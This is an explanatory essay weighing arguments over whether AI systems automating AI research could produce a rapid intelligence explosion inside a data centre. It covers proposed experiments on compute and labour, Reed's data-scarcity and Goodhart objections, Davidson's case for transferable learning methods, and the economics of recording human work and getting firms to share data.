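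Like Reed, Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the loop could speed up without making AI much more useful in work where data is scarce and programs can't check the results.

### Experiments that could settle it

An AI company could measure the elasticity directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then comparing their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to survey research managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

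However, researchers would learn very little from doubling the inputs. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises output by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and a manager could hardly tell the two apart by guessing. Ten times the labour would raise output 1.8-fold in one case and 4.3-fold in the other, so a useful trial would need large differences between teams, which are much easier to arrange with AI agents than with people. If teams with ten times the labour and the same compute made more than about three times the progress, that would support the view that ideas can replace chips. If they made less than twice as much, a shortage of compute would probably stop a software intelligence explosion early.

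Even a clear result might not hold at a larger scale, so researchers would also need to take improvements that automated teams had found in small runs and test them in much larger ones. If most still worked, small trials would be enough and Whitfill and Wu's first model would be closer to the truth. If most failed, the number of large experiments would be the limit on progress. Only a few companies have enough chips for this test.

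Another randomised trial could give some researchers a newer model and others an older one, to measure how much the extra capability helps. Anthropic could have done this with Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But researchers differ from one another by much more than 15%, so the trial would need many participants or a bigger gap between the models. It would also have to measure research results rather than lines of code, which would exaggerate the benefit.

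Companies could answer some of these questions by publishing what they already know. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose the training compute of models released since 2024 and their spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers. The training compute figures would help researchers estimate the rate of efficiency progress. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

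## The forecast of an intelligence explosion inside a data centre

In the scenario *AI 2027*, a leading company's AI systems become able to do all of its coding in March 2027, and about a year later AI surpasses people at nearly everything. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives one year as the median length of this period, with wide error margins. The period starts with a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply, and ends with superintelligence. The company adds no computing power for training during this period.

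The forecasters have since revised the starting date. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had, and Transformer reports that Kokotajlo then moved his own forecast 11 months closer. A later start doesn't by itself mean a slower explosion. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, also expects AI systems to take over AI research from end to end, though he calls this a reluctant view because the implications are so large.

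Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the forecasters place the explosion inside a data centre because it would avoid most physical delays there, such as building factories and satisfying regulators. The team also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but the same computing power, and most said somewhat faster. The forecast depends on such gains compounding. Even if there were enough chips for experiments to allow that, the compounding might stall for lack of data about the outside world.

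### Work that leaves no usable record

Reed begins his case against the forecast by claiming that skill needs practice. AI systems have very uneven abilities, which he thinks reflect what developers gave them to practise. Mechanize describes an engineer spending a week on a training environment that fixes one observed failure. If progress works like that, automating AI research gives a company better AI research, but somebody still has to add the other skills one by one. Reed admits that reinforcement learning may generalise better, but in May 2026 he had seen no compelling evidence that it does. Anthropic's later claim about Claude Fable 5.2 and robots would be such evidence if outsiders could check it.

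Reed adds that for most work, the web has plenty of advice but hardly any record of the steps, so training a language model on most jobs is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Code is the main exception, because the code on the web is the work itself. His example is Dominion, a card game that Claude could write about convincingly but did not play well. This shows that advice is a poor substitute for practice, but a developer could still provide the practice, because Dominion has exact rules and a model could play it millions of times.

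Reed then asks how much progress today's companies would have made in coding if the internet had never existed. He guesses that replacing the code on it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Ten billion hours is five million working years, at 2,000 hours a year. He thinks most other kinds of work are now in the position coding would have been in without the internet.

Reed doubts that language models have become much more sample-efficient so far, and he thinks greater efficiency would be useless anyway "if the sum of relevant data is 0". The logic is correct, but zero is an exaggeration for most jobs, since companies raising money or negotiating contracts produce emails, drafts and minutes. AI companies mostly can't access those records, though, so the supply available to them may be close to zero.

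Reed also doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. Some information exists only once people act. Whether customers will pay for a new product depends on choices they haven't made yet, so even an extremely intelligent simulator couldn't look the answer up. Reed associates this idea with the economist Friedrich Hayek and calls it the more speculative part of his case. The idea rules out learning a market entirely from inside a data centre. But human founders can't simulate their customers either, and some succeed after a handful of attempts, so the argument doesn't show how much contact with a market a good learner would need.

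He compares the isolated AI system to himself playing Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and within about five minutes of play the plan is useless. A computer could play this game against itself too, but it would not learn how people bargain and betray one another, because its opponents would be copies of itself.

The last part of Reed's argument, which explains his essay's title, rests on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Suppose Claude 8 has to make Claude 9 better at winning the American presidency, using only a test of campaigning that somebody wrote. It can raise the score, but it can't check whether Claude 9 would win more votes. Reed expects an isolated data centre to produce a "Goodhart Singularity", in which scores shoot up while ability in the outside world hardly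 changes. He sees the gap between SWE-bench's automatic grades and the maintainers' verdicts as a small example.

### Learning methods that carry over

In a Forethought essay, Davidson forecasts that AI systems will first become superhuman at AI research, while their skill at very different kinds of work may grow much more slowly until they have data about it. The forecast in *AI 2027* is bolder, and Reed's point about missing records counts mainly against it.

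Davidson expects the data centre to produce a better way of learning. He argues that learning methods transfer very well even though trained networks don't, as AlphaZero showed with board games. Researchers developed the Transformer for language, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among people who hunted on the savanna, and their descendants use it for string theory. Davidson therefore thinks that if automated researchers found a method that learned digital tasks from very few examples, it would very likely learn physical jobs from little real-world data too.

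He adds that companies could aim for transfer, whereas evolution never did. They would develop a method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, and keep changing it until it passed. For example, they might develop a method on mathematics and coding, then test it on World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and government computer systems, and finally on a few tasks outside the data centre.

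The method would have to be new, because making current networks larger can't close the gap with people. Patel makes this argument in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on data, using the formula from the Chinchilla study of 2022:

L = E + a/N^0.34 + b/D^0.28

L is the model's loss, N is its number of weights, D is its number of training tokens, and E, a and b are constants. When a developer splits its computing power optimally between model size and data, the first fraction is about 0.82 times the second. An infinitely large network would remove the first fraction, so the second could grow by 82% without raising the loss. That would cut the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel estimates that people need thousands to millions of times less data than these models.

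Davidson suggests four ways to do better:

- more efficient training from scratch, though he is unsure this alone would reach human level
- learning within the context window, with the model storing "thoughts" in its own internal code instead of words
- synthetic data, which would stretch a small amount of real data further
- a wide search for entirely new methods

He expects some combination to work, since the human brain proves that efficient learning is possible, though it doesn't show how long the search would take.

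### Two costs that Davidson accepts

Davidson grants that data would slow the explosion in two ways. The first concerns data quality, which developers have improved mainly by drawing on existing human skill. They filter out bad pages, buy demonstrations from experts and build practice tasks around existing software. According to the annotated version of the essay in the Forethought newsletter, OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for this purpose. Once AI systems do better work than the best bankers, developers will have nobody to buy such demonstrations from.

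AI systems would then have to produce the better data themselves. For example, a model could spend a long time on a problem, and its developer could train the next model to reach the same answer quickly. Davidson thinks this will work, partly because setting and checking a hard problem is often easier than solving it. But producing data this way uses scarce computing power, and he expects it to be harder than copying experts.

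The other problem comes from new techniques. Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. If an AI system invents a successor, no such literature will exist for it. Adding a handful of the system's own papers to the training data would not help much, because current models need to see an idea in many settings before they can use it well. Automated researchers might therefore work as well as people with existing techniques but fall behind when using the ones they invent. A company could have its models write a large and varied literature for each new technique, but that takes time and computing power. It could also avoid promising techniques that its models would struggle to understand, which would slow progress too.

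Davidson would be surprised if the two factors together made the explosion take more than twice as long. He offers this as a judgement and doesn't derive it from data.

### Whether each step still takes less time

His argument that progress would keep accelerating rests on the assumption that the handicap is about the same at every step. In his own example, the move from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI takes six months instead of four, and the next move takes six weeks instead of one month. Both moves take 50% longer, so the second is still much shorter than the first.

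Suppose that, without a data shortage, the first step would take 12 months, the second 6, the third 3 and so on. The total would never exceed 24 months, however many steps there were. The table compares this case with three kinds of handicap.

| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total for all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 24 months |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 36 months |
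| 50% longer at first, and the multiplier grows by half at each step | 18 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 72 months |
| 50% longer at first, and the multiplier doubles at each step | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | no limit |

If each step would naturally take 1/s as long as the one before, and the handicap multiplies by g at each step, then each step actually takes g/s as long as the one before. The steps therefore shrink only if g is smaller than s. With s = 2, a handicap that doubles at each step is just enough to stop the acceleration. In the third case the steps still shrink, but an explosion that would have taken two years takes six, far beyond Davidson's limit.

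In his view, the handicap stays constant because no step above the level of the best experts can draw on human data, so the second step is at no greater disadvantage than the first. He is even more hopeful about new techniques, because the handicap would disappear once AI systems learned as efficiently as people.

Human data may lose its value gradually, not suddenly as the first of these reasons assumes. Davidson notes that training on purely synthetic data often works worse than mixing in some human data. The first new technique would resemble what people have written about, but the fifth might not, so the old material could become less useful at each step. Experts would also find work harder to judge the further it went beyond their own.

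Mathematics provides some evidence for Davidson. Models improved quickly on FrontierMath's hardest problems and then on open questions, with no visible slowdown as they approached the level of experts. But proof checkers are as reliable on hard proofs as on easy ones, and a judge of corporate strategy might get worse as the problems get harder. Nathan Lambert's claim in Interconnects that "every subsequent task is getting more expensive to solve" could count against Davidson, since it fits a growing handicap. However, ordinary diminishing returns would produce the same pattern, and forecasts of an explosion already include them.

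The history of pretraining makes the assumption look less safe. In the experiment by Patel and his co-author, better-chosen training text accounted for at least half of the efficiency gain in small models since 2019, and people wrote most of the text available. If automated researchers found no substitute for such gains, software might improve half as fast for the same growth in research. That would halve r, the returns to research, for example from 1.3, at which progress accelerates, to 0.65, at which it slows down.

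Davidson accepts this reasoning for algorithms that help mainly in larger training runs. He treats data quality differently because he expects AI systems to make the missing data with extra work. If this multiplies the total work by a constant factor, progress is slower but r stays the same. If better data becomes steadily harder to make, r falls.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes experiments that could help to decide this by isolating the role of data in software gains. A company could also take several techniques that researchers invented after a model's training data ended, and measure how much practice material the model needs to use each one well. If the amount stayed level or fell from one generation of techniques to the next, that would support Davidson. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

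### Whether the examples were picked after they worked

AlphaZero, the Transformer and the human brain are all famous because they succeeded in more than one field. Far more learning methods worked on their first problem and failed on the next, but few people remember them. A fair estimate of how often methods transfer would take those that looked promising at a given date and count how many later worked in other fields. Even successful approaches work better in some fields than in others. Pretraining on huge datasets transformed work with text, for example, but hardly helped networks predict how cells respond to altered genes.

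Davidson's forecast depends on a method that can still learn from little data when it is applied to a new domain, and of his three examples only human learning has done that. AlphaZero's method carried over to new games, but it played each one an enormous number of times. The Transformer works for robots, but developers still give it thousands of hours of demonstrations.

The human case is also biased, because people invented writing, algebra and accountancy and kept the forms that other people could learn. Modern jobs exist because human brains can do them, so it is less surprising that a brain shaped by hunting copes with them. This could help Davidson too, if a digital learner came to resemble a human one closely enough, but it is no reason to expect that any efficient learner would cope with those jobs.

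Reed raises a related doubt, asking how isolated researchers could compare learning methods without the varied set of real problems that evolution had. Davidson's plan to test methods on unfamiliar digital tasks answers part of this, and a method can fail such tests. But digital tasks have features in common. Most give quick results, a program can reset them, and nobody changes their behaviour in response. A method could pass every digital test by exploiting these features and then do badly at running a sales team.

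However, AI companies do have some real problems to learn from. Their own AI research gives them one complete workplace, and Reed agrees that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for coding and some legal and marketing work. Comparing learning methods also takes far less data than training on every job. A company would need to try each method on about 80 jobs to distinguish one that can learn 80% of jobs from one that can learn 60%, at the usual statistical standards.

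It could run those trials side by side. But if a system needed six months on the job before anyone could tell whether it had learned, each round of redesign would take six months, and five rounds would take two and a half years. Collecting more data at once would not shorten the delay, because it would come from waiting for results, as in slow laboratory work.

### A poor learner designing a better one

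In his December 2025 essay, Patel objects to an earlier stage of the forecast, which he describes as a plan to build automated researchers first and leave them to solve efficient learning. He compares the plan to a shopkeeper who loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. He finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has defeated people for most of a century.

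He also points out that companies spend money teaching models skills such as making a consultant's slides, which a model doesn't need in order to automate a top AI researcher. He takes this spending as a sign that the companies expect models to remain poor learners. This is weak evidence, since such skills also bring in revenue, as Patel's later essay acknowledges.

One reply to Patel is that quantity can make up for quality. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports Davidson's view that perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations today, while a company could run thousands or millions of AI copies at that level. If each of a million copies had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the right idea, at least one would almost certainly find it. But copies of one model are not independent, and if they all lack the judgement to recognise the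 idea, they will all miss it.

A better reply is that a designer doesn't need to have the ability it designs. AlphaZero's developers could not play chess at its level, and evolution produced the human brain even though evolution can't learn within a lifetime. An AI researcher needs to propose learning methods, run them and notice which ones learn faster from less data, and a program can score the methods on this. The mathematical results of 2026 also show that systems with very inefficient training can solve problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

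This answers the claim that it is impossible, but leaves open how long it would take. Evolution had an immense amount of time. Current agents are better at engineering than at choosing what to try, and research judgement is the part of the job with the fewest examples to learn from. A reader of Davidson's essay on the Forethought newsletter argues that good taste in research goes out of date as the field moves, so a researcher has to keep renewing it from a few recent results, which takes efficient learning. An explosion might therefore be difficult until AI systems learn about as efficiently as people.

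Davidson answers that people would do those parts of the work at first. His explosion starts when a company's AI systems alone would make as much progress as its human researchers alone. Together they might do the equivalent of ten times as much thinking. If thinking accounts for about half of research progress and computing for the rest, software would improve about √10, or roughly three, times as fast. By this rough estimate, the systems could speed up the search for better learning methods while their judgement was still poor. In a later essay, Patel no longer calls the idea implausible. He leaves open whether such systems could solve the remaining problems and says that people think clumsily about what very fast progress from language models would look like.

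### Four months of recordings

Both sides accept that an AI system would still need real data to learn real jobs. According to Transformer, both also expect AI to need new discoveries about learning, and they mainly disagree about when those discoveries will come. Reed does not think superintelligence is impossible, and he doubts that the world will look normal in 50 years.

Davidson estimates how quickly people could supply the data. For each job, 1,000 people would record their screens and wear cameras for four months:

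1,000 people × 4 months = 4,000 months ≈ 333 years

That is more than eight careers of 40 years each. It equals about 667,000 working hours, more than the 500,000 hours behind Generalist's GEN-1 robot model, but only about 1/15,000 of the five million working years implied by Reed's thought experiment about coding without the internet. Most of that last difference arises because Reed assumes present methods, while Davidson assumes a method that learns as people do.

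Money would not be the main obstacle. Recording a thousand different jobs this way would take a million people. At a hypothetical fee of $1,000 a month each, the recording would cost $4 billion, less than Will DePue's estimate of a year's spending on outside data vendors.

Recording a thousand people for four months produces 333 years of experience, but no recording covers the whole of a project that takes a year. The recordings would show every stage of such projects, with different people at each stage, but would seldom show both a decision and its eventual result. This makes them much less useful than their total length suggests for jobs in which results come slowly, which are often the jobs with the most responsibility.

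Reed imagines something similar at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. According to Transformer, he suspects that even if every employee wore a camera and explained their work, a developer would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and learning to use the new kind of data would take more time. If each round took four months of recording and two of training, six rounds would take three years. Davidson's estimate of a few months therefore holds only if the learning method works on almost the first try.

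### Whether firms would hand over their records

Employers would also have to agree to the recordings. Davidson is more uncertain about this than about the time, because firms don't want to help their competitors. He says companies that sell AI to businesses currently win customers by promising never to train on their data.

He thinks a high enough price would change this, because AI trained on many firms' data could create far more value than any one firm earns from keeping its own. But he also gives an example in which firms might still refuse to sell. Three firms in the sandwich industry supply bread, butter and cheese, and each makes $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third firm now controls the scarce ingredient and takes $4. The two that sold are left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they made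 before. Every firm would like to be the one that holds out, so perhaps none will sell, even though all could be better off if they did.

Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is. An AI company could weaken the incentive with an offer that takes effect only if all three accept, since a firm that refused would go back to making $1. Arranging such an offer across a real industry with hundreds of firms would be slow.

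He puts more trust in exclusive deals, in which the AI company trains a model on one firm's data for that firm's use alone. Investors have started to back a similar idea. Clark reports that Noeri, a start-up founded by two Stanford professors, has raised $110 million to develop models that rely on the private data of separate organisations. The funding shows that investors hope firms will agree to such arrangements, but it doesn't show that firms have agreed.

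Whether exclusive deals would supply enough data depends on how efficiently the AI system learns. A firm with 20 people in a job could record about seven years of work in four months. That would be plenty for a system that learned as efficiently as a new employee, but far too little for today's methods, so with those methods firms' refusal to pool their data would matter a great deal.

Davidson also expects competition to wear down resistance, because a firm can't hold out for long once a rival has automated. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion. His guess doesn't cover hospitals, schools, courts and government departments, which face less competition and hold some of the most sensitive records.

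If firms refuse to share their data, AI companies could go into business themselves. Reed suggests that they might take over one industry at a time, or build factories and pay the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. They would then own the data, but they would have to construct buildings, hire staff and find customers at the ordinary pace of the economy. The forecast of an intelligence explosion inside a data centre assumes that AI progress can avoid these delays.
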